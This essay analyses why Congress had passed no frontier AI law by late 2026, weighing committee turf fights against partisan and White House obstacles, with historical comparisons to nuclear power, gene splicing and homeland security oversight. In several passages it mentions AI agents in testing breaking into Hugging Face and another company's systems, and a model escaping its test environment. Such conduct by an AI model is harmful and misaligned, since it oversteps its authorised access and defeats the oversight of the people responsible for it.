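The September 2026 talks on a Senate AI safety bill took place mostly within one committee. Ted Cruz, the Commerce chair, was working with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on the successor to their earlier bill, and Thune, as majority leader, could influence when it reached the floor. If fights between committees were the main obstacle to AI legislation, this bill should have been one of the easiest to advance.

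*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's ranking member, had raised concerns on X the day before. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still considered it the most likely vehicle for action that year.

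The draft went further than Cruz's earlier proposals. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

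That combination suggests a bargain in which Democrats would get binding federal duties and Republicans would get one national standard. But Roll Call reported on September 15 that Cantwell had given feedback in the past but was not then part of the negotiations, and that she opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption by a weak federal standard. The same day, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican whip, said he did not see a solution far enough along to get a vote. Several Republican senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch.

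By September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress, and that this frustrated him. At the end of November there was still no consensus bill.

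The disputes reporters described were about how strict the federal standard should be and what would happen to state laws. Cruz could hold a markup without Cantwell's consent, and Republicans had the votes to report a bill without Democrats. But a party-line bill would have had little chance of reaching 60 votes on the floor, so Cantwell's objections mattered mainly as a sign of what other Democrats would accept.

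Divided jurisdiction may have made agreement slightly harder. While Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking Senate leaders for a vote on their own testing bill, which would use a different department. Senators who disliked the Commerce draft could support that bill and still say they favored AI safety. However, a single party or committee can also produce competing bills, as Democrats did that year.

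### Chip controls in the defense bill

Advanced chips matter to frontier risk because developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Export controls on chips involve more committees than the Commerce draft did. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs write the export laws, the Department of Commerce grants the licenses, and the Armed Services committees manage the annual defense bill, which lawmakers have used to try to tighten the controls.

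An earlier attempt to limit chip sales, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted to add it to the defense bill, but Semafor noted that year that a measure restricting sales of advanced chips to China had fallen out of the bill. Nvidia had lobbied against the measure with the White House's backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

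The House passed its next defense bill on July 22, 2026. *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would authorize roughly $1.15 trillion and that the House attached the SAVE America Act, a measure on voter eligibility. The defense bill can evidently carry subjects far from defense. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new chip measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was added the same month. By the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

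The politics changed in November, with a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On November 16 the Department of Commerce released an interim final rule (one that can take effect before the agency finishes taking public comments) to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. Three days later Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

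Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Scott endorsed them shortly before chairing a televised hearing at which Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

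The package has three parts. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centers abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators had softened its repair rules, so companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

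None of this was law as of December 4. Leaders expected to release the text of the defense bill within days, but both chambers would still have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it. Until then the government can license, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell.

Committee boundaries mattered here because Scott could have held up a provision that the Armed Services committees were willing to include. But they cannot explain why the outcome looks different this year, because they did not change between 2025 and 2026. Scott chaired Banking in both years, and the measure was part of the same kind of bill. The scandal and Nvidia's apparent change of position explain the difference better. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall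 the comment.

Agreement between the parties seems to have mattered more than the number of committees. A bill in one committee stalled, while the chip measures, which needed the consent of several committees, are close to passing. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, supported all three chip bills, but the leading Democrat on Commerce opposed the terms under discussion in that committee. Two cases cannot settle whether divided jurisdiction makes policy incoherent, and the chip measures are narrower than a general AI safety law.

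### The New York Times report on turf fights

The most direct claim that committees are fighting over AI comes from a New York Times report in late November 2026. According to the summary in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), bipartisan efforts were gaining momentum but faced difficulty because Congress legislates slowly and committees disputed jurisdiction.

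That is good evidence that turf fights cause delay, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause, since the summary lists them alongside the general slowness of Congress. Faisal goes further and says that committee turf fights, "not policy", are blocking the first AI law. Yet the same article describes policy disagreements over whether testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should override state laws, and notes that Trump would have to sign any bill.

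The most specific obstacle in the article is that Brett Guthrie, the chair of House Energy and Commerce, said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. This was not a fight between committees either, because the House had made his committee the primary one for the bill. A new AI committee would also have a chair who could refuse to move a bill. Competition for credit may have played a part, since Scalise had publicly favored Guthrie over Obernolte, but those two serve on the same committee.

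Ruben Gallego, who wants a Senate select committee on AI, said the way the two chambers are set up "cannot match the speed of it", a complaint that is partly about structure. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, compared the Senate to a glacier. His complaint is about pace, and moving AI to a different committee might do little to speed the Senate up.

Trahan and Obernolte's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge of a new Office of AI Security, whereas the July text would have let the secretary of commerce appoint the official. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released another outline, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. A bipartisan House caucus of more than two dozen members is looking for common ground between the proposals. Because the caucus has no jurisdiction, it would be a sensible way around rivalry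 between committees if that were the only problem, but it cannot mark up bills.

### Other causes of deadlock

Legislators disagree about AI within parties as well as between them, and they would do so even if one committee had jurisdiction. In June, Roll Call described Democrats as split between compromising with Republicans and holding out for sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat undercut Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan draft. In March, Republicans disagreed with one another over the White House framework, including over AI's effects on children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

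The White House is probably a larger obstacle than divided jurisdiction. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a president who opposes a bill can deter lawmakers from working on it. But Trump has not opposed every federal AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reported that the March roadmap asked Congress for a law that supported the industry and kept some safeguards. He opposes limits on American AI companies, which rules out many proposals on frontier risk but leaves preemption available.

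In late 2025 Nvidia helped keep a chip limit out of the defense bill, while technology companies that wanted preemption failed to get it into the same bill. Lobbyists did better when they wanted Congress to do nothing. They have that advantage under any committee structure, but each additional committee that claims jurisdiction gives them another place to ask for a provision to be dropped.

Campaign money may also discourage members from supporting strict rules. According to Semafor, Leading the Future began in 2025 with $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI cofounder. Michigan Public reported that super PACs tied to OpenAI investors entered a Democratic primary in Manhattan after Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, became a candidate. Neither report shows that a member of Congress changed a vote.

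The election calendar explains much of the timing in fall 2026. NPR noted that after the industry's warnings in September, most members were due to leave Washington until after the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. But the calendar cannot explain why Congress passed no general law on frontier models in 2023 and 2024, despite holding many AI hearings.

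In *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* (2020), Jonathan Lewallen argues that party leaders have gained more control over which bills get a vote, so committees are less certain that the bills they work on will get one. Committees have responded by spending more time on oversight and less on legislation. Lewallen tested this against other explanations and found that partisanship alone did not account for the change.

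AI fits this pattern well. Several committees held hearings on the agent attacks, but very few frontier AI bills have reached a markup. Lewallen's evidence predates the current debate, so the fit could be a coincidence. If he is right, giving one committee jurisdiction over AI would help less than supporters hope unless party leaders also promised floor time for that committee's bills.

Disagreement over preemption and how strict the rules should be, together with White House opposition, seems enough to explain why no frontier AI law passed in 2026. Turf fights between committees probably added some delay. They would matter more without the other obstacles, because several committees would then be trying to move different bills at once. That could begin in January, when Democrats take over the committees, although Trump will still be president.

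### The case for overlap

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *The Politics of Information* (2015), argue that overlapping committees can be useful. Solving a well-understood problem takes expertise and clear responsibility, but finding a new one takes many people looking from different directions, because nobody knows in advance which view will matter. Reducing the overlap can therefore make the government less likely to notice that something is wrong.

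The argument depends on the committees having at least partly independent sources of information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each committee has a 30 percent chance of noticing a new danger. If five committees search independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five rely on the same newspaper story, either all of them notice or none do, and the chance stays at 30 percent.

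Overlapping jurisdiction seems to have worked in the case of chip smuggling. House Foreign Affairs published license information, and Senate Banking questioned Huang under public scrutiny. Political Wire listed a story saying that Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs Senate Intelligence, would push an Nvidia inquiry even if it implicated Trump. On November 23, after Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive, Hakeem Jeffries promised an investigation of both the company and the Department of Commerce, according to Hendrix and Jackson. Some of this work is duplicated, but the committees have different powers and contacts, and a chair who wanted to protect Nvidia could not have blocked every inquiry.

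The record on loss of control is more mixed. By September 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in, an Armed Services witness, a House Judiciary member, and Hawley and Blumenthal in their testing bill had all raised loss of control or self-improving AI. A single AI committee whose chair was mainly interested in competition with China might have heard less about it.

However, noticing the danger did not lead to a law, and none of those committees had clear responsibility for the next step. Baumgartner and Jones's distinction would predict this weakness, since Congress now needs a remedy for loss of control more than it needs to discover the problem again. That would favor more clearly assigning responsibility for writing the rules while leaving several committees free to investigate.

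### AI used inside laboratories

Overlapping jurisdiction helps much less with AI that companies use internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, and developers also use unreleased models for their own research. Outsiders learn about problems with such models mainly when a company discloses them. Five committees that depend on the same companies for information resemble the second version of the example, in which adding committees barely improves the odds.

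Many proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and the Energy Department bill, take effect mainly when a company releases a model. Cantwell's framework would cover more of what happens inside the laboratory but has no bill text yet. California's law already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. A federal bill that overrode that law without an equivalent requirement would leave internal use with even less oversight.

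Access to information would help more than another committee. A law could require companies to report on their internal use of AI, or a chair could subpoena the records. Democrats have already promised many investigations for 2027, which Hendrix and Jackson sort under ten headings, including AI companies, chips and data centers. Whether any of them covers internal use will depend on what the chairs ask for.

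For now the White House has gone further on this point than Congress, though only through voluntary commitments. AI executives signed its accord on September 29, the same day that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were reported to have stalled. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

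The accord therefore covers how companies manage risk internally, which most of the bills barely address. It leaves liability and preemption to Congress and the courts, since voluntary commitments cannot create a right to sue or override a state law. A company that missed the December deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

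## Nuclear power and biotechnology under one committee and under many

Congress has used both single and divided committee jurisdiction for technologies that frightened people. From 1946 to 1977, one joint House-Senate committee handled nearly all atomic energy legislation. After scientists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, at least four committees took up the subject, and none of their bills on it became law.

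### A dispute over referral in 1945

In October 1945, two months after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the Truman administration sent Congress a bill drafted by the War Department that would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission close to the military. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, which approved it the next month. Several senators opposed sending it to their own Military Affairs Committee because they feared this would suggest that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument", according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee that Congress eventually created.

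Brien McMahon, a first-term Connecticut Democrat, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee instead and became its chair. His bill for civilian control became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Civilian control won partly because of the choice of committee and partly because the White House had turned against the War Department's bill, which would have limited the president's power to remove commissioners.

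### What the joint committee could do

The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, and the act required both chambers to send it every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy, civilian or military. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to write legislation. It normally gave the House and Senate the same bill with identical reports. If the chambers passed different versions, its members made up the conference committee. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the yearly AEC authorization bills needed a conference.

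The act also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and a 1954 amendment required the same of the Defense Department on atomic matters. Other committees could not see most of this information. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served for 18 years on Senate Armed Services without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

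From 1951, the committee could also intervene before the AEC acted. The agency had to submit certain decisions to it, beginning with plans to share restricted data with other countries, and then wait 30 days while Congress was in session. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way, so a new committee could not have quite the same power.

### A committee that promoted what it oversaw

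The committee's members shared the goal of promoting nuclear power, though the 1946 act did not require them to. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its "positive sense of mission" set it apart from other committees more than its joint membership did. It rejected budget ceilings that ruled out programs it wanted and used authorization bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed. Green and Rosenthal concluded that under ordinary committees, the national investment would almost certainly have been smaller and the technology less advanced.

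The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was fairly passive until late 1949 and gradually became dominant during the 1950s. Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and had no strong interest in it, so they usually accepted the one proposal the committee offered them. Many important questions never reached public debate because the committee settled them privately with the executive branch.

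The committee usually described nuclear technology as a national asset, the danger as moving too slowly, and the remedy as building more. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that a small, settled group of policymakers tends to filter out information that does not fit its understanding of a subject. Their examples include civilian nuclear power, where the pursuit of scientific progress crowded out other concerns. Power Magazine, a trade publication, similarly argues that the 1946 act removed the competition among congressional committees that usually brings different interests into a debate.

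### How safety critics found other committees

In 1954 Congress shifted the emphasis of nuclear policy from weapons toward civilian power. As commercial reactors began to operate, groups worried about reactor safety argued that the AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated the technology. Only the joint committee could receive bills on the subject, but it could not stop other committees from holding hearings. Nuclear power was one of the four issues in Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner's study of hearings held without a bill.

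Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, note that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter" and two decades later were just as sure that it was dangerous. To trace this change, the two political scientists coded records of congressional hearings and press coverage for nuclear power and seven other issues. Their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) found that hearings on nuclear power became more frequent and more critical, and that more committees held them. Baumgartner and Jones call the earlier arrangement a policy monopoly, in which one group controls both the institutions that decide a question and the accepted way of describing it.

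In their explanation, the two kinds of change reinforced each other. Critics who found a sympathetic committee got publicity, which gave more committees a reason to hold hearings. The order of events in any particular year is harder to establish. By the early 1970s, some of the joint committee's own members had begun to doubt its commitment to nuclear power, so the criticism probably did not come only from outside committees.

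### The end of the AEC and the joint committee

In 1974 a House select committee under Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the joint committee. The House did not go that far, but on October 8 it directed its Interior Committee to continuously review non-military nuclear energy, including waste disposal. That fall President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its safety and licensing work, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development.

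The law ended the conflict of interest inside the AEC, but the joint committee still oversaw both the promotion and the regulation of nuclear power. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The House's Democratic majority stripped it of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

*Public Law 95-110* (1977) transferred the joint committee's records to the committees with jurisdiction over each subject, with duplicate copies where committees shared jurisdiction. It also required the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep those committees "fully and currently informed". The right to information therefore outlasted the joint committee, and several committees could hold it at once. Congress used the same wording when it created both Intelligence committees in the 1970s. It could give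 its existing committees a similar right to information about federal AI testing without first deciding whether to create a joint committee for AI.

The nuclear case suggests that a single committee can keep one frame in place for a long time, and that critics may need a different committee to change the policy. It does not show that a committee with sole jurisdiction will always promote what it oversees. The leaders of both chambers chose the joint committee's members, who had a strong interest in nuclear weapons and power, and a committee of skeptics might have opposed them just as persistently.

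### Gene splicing before four committees

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s scientists could insert it into bacteria, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how researchers voluntarily stopped some experiments, and how about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on terms for resuming.

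In June 1976 NIH turned those terms into guidelines, which matched a laboratory's safety equipment to the risk of the experiment. At first they bound only researchers funded by NIH. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines for the work they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat who led the Senate's health subcommittee, thought the Asilomar scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976 the Senate passed his bill for a commission on new biomedical science, but it died in the House, as Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) recount in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*. They count 14 distinct bills on recombinant DNA between the publication of the guidelines and the end of 1978, all introduced by Democrats.

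Four committees held hearings in 1977. The table draws on the list in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Committee | Title of the 1977 hearings | Days | Printed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Interstate and Foreign Commerce (health subcommittee) | Recombinant DNA Research Act of 1977 | 3, in March | 480 |
| House Science and Technology | Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research | 12, March to September | 1,293 |
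| Senate Human Resources (health subcommittee) | Recombinant DNA Regulation Act, 1977 | 1, in April | 472 |
| Senate Commerce (science subcommittee) | Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research | 3, in November | 432 |

The two health subcommittees began with bills to regulate laboratories. The House Science Committee spent four times as many days as the House health subcommittee on what the research meant for science policy. When the Science Committee's hearings resumed on September 7, Ray Thornton, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the subcommittee holding them, said the emphasis that day would be on "the effect of ethics on science policy", according to the transcript in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1977).

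The bills were drafted along the same lines. One House bill, the *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), was an amendment to the Public Health Service Act, which suited the House Commerce Committee's long-standing jurisdiction over health. In the Senate, Kennedy's S. 1217 went to the Human Resources Committee. The bill would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. A critic told Fields that the bill's local safety committees would also give lay people too much authority.

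### Why none of the bills passed

The Human Resources Committee approved Kennedy's bill in July 1977. On October 26, the Senate put it on the calendar under the heading "Subject on the Table" at the request of Majority Leader Robert Byrd. A week later, a Commerce subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, opened hearings on how to regulate the research. This looks like a contest between committees, and the second set of hearings may have helped senators who wanted to wait.

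The House record fits that explanation much less well. Members introduced a new bill, H.R. 11192, on February 28, 1978. The Commerce Committee reported it on March 24, and the Science Committee followed on April 21. The bill never reached the floor, even though two committees with rival claims had approved it within eight weeks, with dissenting views in each report.

The bill was also fairly modest by then. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper by Zimmerman on the House health subcommittee's letterhead, described it as a two-year interim measure to extend NIH's safety requirements to private as well as public research. Chira wrote in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* that the most disputed clause would have preempted local rules. Maryland, New York and several university towns had adopted their own rules, and some members of Congress wanted to leave regulation to them.

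Scientists also lobbied hard against regulation. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some who first raised the alarm had concluded from new findings that researchers could do the work safely, and were trying to remove the strictest provisions, especially Kennedy's. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 participants in a leading genetics conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. In 1978 researchers used the technique to make human insulin, which Spivak and colleagues suggest may have made the benefits seem more important than the remaining ethical worries.

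The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to disagreement in Congress among members who wanted strong penalties, members who trusted scientists and members who deferred to local governments. That seems a better explanation than competition for jurisdiction, because these members would have disagreed within a single committee too.

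A later bill supports the same conclusion. In January 1980 Stevenson proposed requiring only that people not covered by the NIH guidelines notify the health secretary of their genetic engineering work. The Senate sent his bill to the Labor and Human Resources Committee rather than to his own, probably because the health department would receive the notifications. By then even a notification requirement had little support, and Congress took no action on the bill.

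The framing of biotechnology also changed. Stevenson's subcommittee held hearings on regulating recombinant DNA in 1977 and a hearing on its industrial applications in May 1980. In June 1981 the House Science Committee held hearings on the commercialization of university research. Neither committee's jurisdiction had changed much, so the likelier causes are a better safety record and the prospect of a new industry. Four committees had produced several frames at once, but they did not keep the cautious ones after the fear subsided.

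### Old statutes for a new technology

NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence accumulated. In 1981 it exempted experiments with the most common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which made up about 80 percent of studies. Some scientists wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

As companies began to develop products, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy chose to rely on existing law. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, divided the work among three agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would handle foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture would handle risks to plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency would handle pesticides and certain microorganisms. The government would judge a product mainly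 by its characteristics and intended use, rather than by whether its maker had used gene splicing.

A corn plant with a gene for making its own insecticide might therefore be regulated as a plant pest by the Department of Agriculture, as a pesticide by the Environmental Protection Agency and as a food by the FDA. Each agency answered to its usual committees, so the framework extended the committees' divisions to the regulation of biotechnology without a vote in Congress. This avoided a fight in Congress over jurisdiction, but a product that fit none of the older statutes could be left without a clear regulator. A similar plan might work reasonably well for AI hiring tools, weapons and medical software. An AI model that escapes from a company's test environment before anyone has sold it for a particular use would be much harder to assign to an agency.

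### Thirty years of biotechnology hearings

*Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) provides the best evidence on which committees took up biotechnology. It examined congressional attention to the subject over 30 years and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones. This fits King's account of how the House Commerce Committee grew, and it suggests that the two Commerce committees would dominate congressional work on AI.

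But the effect varied widely, even within one area of policy. Sheingate concluded that attention depends on how well an issue's features fit the opportunities committee jurisdictions offer. This matters for AI because the Hugging Face break-in suited homeland security committees better than a broad jurisdiction alone would predict. Activity is also a limited measure, since a committee may hold many hearings on a technology and never write a law about it, as the House Science Committee did with its 12 days of hearings in 1977.

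Sheingate's other 2006 article, *Promotion Versus Precaution*, examined how American policy shifted between encouraging biotechnology and restricting it. A later restriction came in December 2015, when Congress barred the FDA from considering applications to alter human genes in ways that children would inherit. Spivak and colleagues note that Congress did this through a provision in a spending law, while scientific bodies were still debating the question, and renewed the ban the following year. Appropriators, who manage a must-pass bill, thus made a binding rule on a subject where the committees that held the 1970s hearings had failed to make one.

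### The objection that biotechnology managed without a statute

An opponent of new AI legislation could argue from this history that the lack of a recombinant DNA law did no harm. According to the National Library of Medicine, no new epidemic pathogen emerged by accident in three decades of the research. Guidelines were also easier to revise than a statute would have been, and a strict 1977 law might have locked in rules that scientists considered unnecessary by 1981.

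The objection is strong, but a good outcome does not prove that the arrangement would have handled a real danger. The hazard seems to have been smaller than people feared, so the guidelines may never have been seriously tested. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution was still sensible because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk. He thinks the early rules delayed research by two or three years at most.

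Walters also considers a weakness that recombinant DNA research shared with nuclear power, where one agency both funded the work and policed it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest at the time. Walters thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well, partly because the advisory committee met in public and later added more members from outside biology, but he still sees good reasons to separate the two jobs. The AEC, by contrast, worked largely in secret under one congressional committee. The comparison suggests that openness may matter as much as the number of committees, and Congress can require openness whether one committee or several have jurisdiction.

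### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The joint committee's methods depended on government ownership. Under the 1946 act the government controlled nuclear materials and ran the program through the AEC, so a committee that knew what the AEC was doing knew most of what was happening. Private companies build the most capable AI models, so a committee with the same powers could question federal officials closely and still learn little about a model its developer had not disclosed. Members of Congress are also far more interested in AI than most of their predecessors were in atomic energy, and would be less willing to accept one committee's proposal.

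Recombinant DNA differs from AI in another way: scientists first paused their work voluntarily, and NIH could punish those who broke its rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients abroad without authorization. NIH restricted his existing grants and, for three years, his ability to win new ones. Federal money paid for most of the research in the 1970s, so few scientists could ignore the threat of losing it. AI companies have also made voluntary commitments, including those their executives signed at the White House in September 2026, but they compete for customers and do not depend on research grants.

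The threat weakened in biology as well once companies paid for more of the work. According to figures Walters cites, the federal government spent slightly more than industry on health research in 1986, but by 1995 industry spent $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. Several years of experiments also reassured the biologists who had asked for a pause, whereas AI testing has added to the evidence of danger. The best-known AI test of 2026 ended with agents breaking into another company's systems.

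## Cybersecurity, data privacy and digital assets under several committees

No single committee has ever controlled cybersecurity, data privacy or digital assets. These fields also resemble AI more than atomic energy did in 1946, because private companies run most computer networks, collect most personal data and issue most digital assets.

### Eighty-eight panels for one department

Cybersecurity policy developed partly within the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks. The House referred the 2002 bill creating the department to 12 committees. It also set up a temporary select committee to collect their recommendations and write the final text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security*. President Bush signed the law about five months after the bill was introduced, so referral to many committees did not prevent fast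 action when both parties wanted it.

Overseeing the new department was harder. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It asked each chamber to choose one permanent committee to lead oversight, and warned that few things in Washington are harder to change than committee jurisdiction.

Congress followed part of this advice. In 2005 the House made its select committee permanent. The Senate gave homeland security to its Governmental Affairs Committee but left the Coast Guard and airport security with Commerce, and much of immigration with Judiciary. In a statement to the House Rules Committee (2014), a member complained that Congress had often reaffirmed existing authority or given several committees overlapping authority. In an advertisement, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) put the number of panels in the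 2011–2012 Congress at 92, along with 27 other caucuses, commissions and groups.

The counts are not exact. Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011) gave the 2004 figure as 86, and all the counts list a committee and its subcommittees separately. Many of these panels could question officials but not write laws for the department.

At a 2014 hearing, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired House Homeland Security, held up a map of the committees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security and called it "dysfunctional". Jamie Gorelick, a former member of the 9/11 Commission, told him that "when everyone is in charge, no one is", according to Defense One's *Why Congress Is the Biggest Obstacle to Stopping the Next Terrorist Attack* (2014). McCaul had an interest in consolidating oversight, since his own committee would have gained most. The department spent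 the equivalent of 66 work-years on congressional inquiries in 2009, but that figure measures officials' workload and gives little indication of whether the country was less safe.

### Homeland security as a weak policy regime

The political scientists Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne called homeland security an "anemic" policy regime in their 2011 article *Constructing Homeland Security*. A policy regime is the set of ideas, institutions and interests through which a government deals with a problem. May and Jochim write in *Policy Regime Perspectives* (2012) that a strong regime has a shared purpose, institutions that keep attention on that purpose, and supporters outside government who defend it.

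Homeland security was weak in all three respects. The Coast Guard still had to rescue boaters and the disaster agency still had to deal with hurricanes, so preventing terrorism never became the whole department's common purpose. Congressional committees continued to oversee the pieces they had overseen before. Few organized groups had a reason to lobby for homeland security as a whole, although many lobbied for particular grants and contracts.

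*Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) compares ten complex problems and names three forces that split policymakers' attention: competing or poorly organized interests, loosely connected institutions, and partisan conflict. Divided committees are therefore only one of the causes. May, Jochim and Pump argue that when committees have little regular contact, each defines the problem to fit its own jurisdiction, which makes delay and impasse more likely. They cite earlier research finding that committees worked on terrorism in a disconnected way after September 11.

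Closely connected committees had a different weakness. In the 2008 financial crisis, the committees that dealt with banking knew each other and the regulators well but could not process events fast enough. Power passed to the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and May and colleagues say Congress essentially gave up its oversight and policymaking role at the height of the crisis.

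The comparison relies on other people's accounts of the ten problems, and the researchers who proposed the three forces also judged how strong each one was, so it is more useful for suggesting causes than for ranking them. May and Jochim also cite research finding that agencies act consistently more often because they share a goal than because they formally coordinate. If the same is true of committees, agreeing on what the problem is would help more than merging them.

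### The 2012 cybersecurity bill

By 2010 at least five committees claimed jurisdiction over cybersecurity, and they described it differently. The table lists the main proposals from 2010 to 2015.

| Committee | Problem as its leaders described it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Owners of power, water and similar systems protected them badly | Federal security standards, overseen by the Department of Homeland Security |
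| Senate Commerce | Industry lacked good practices and trained staff | Standards, training and certification |
| Senate Armed Services (its senior Republican) | The civilian department lacked the skill to stop foreign attackers | A larger role for the National Security Agency and Cyber Command |
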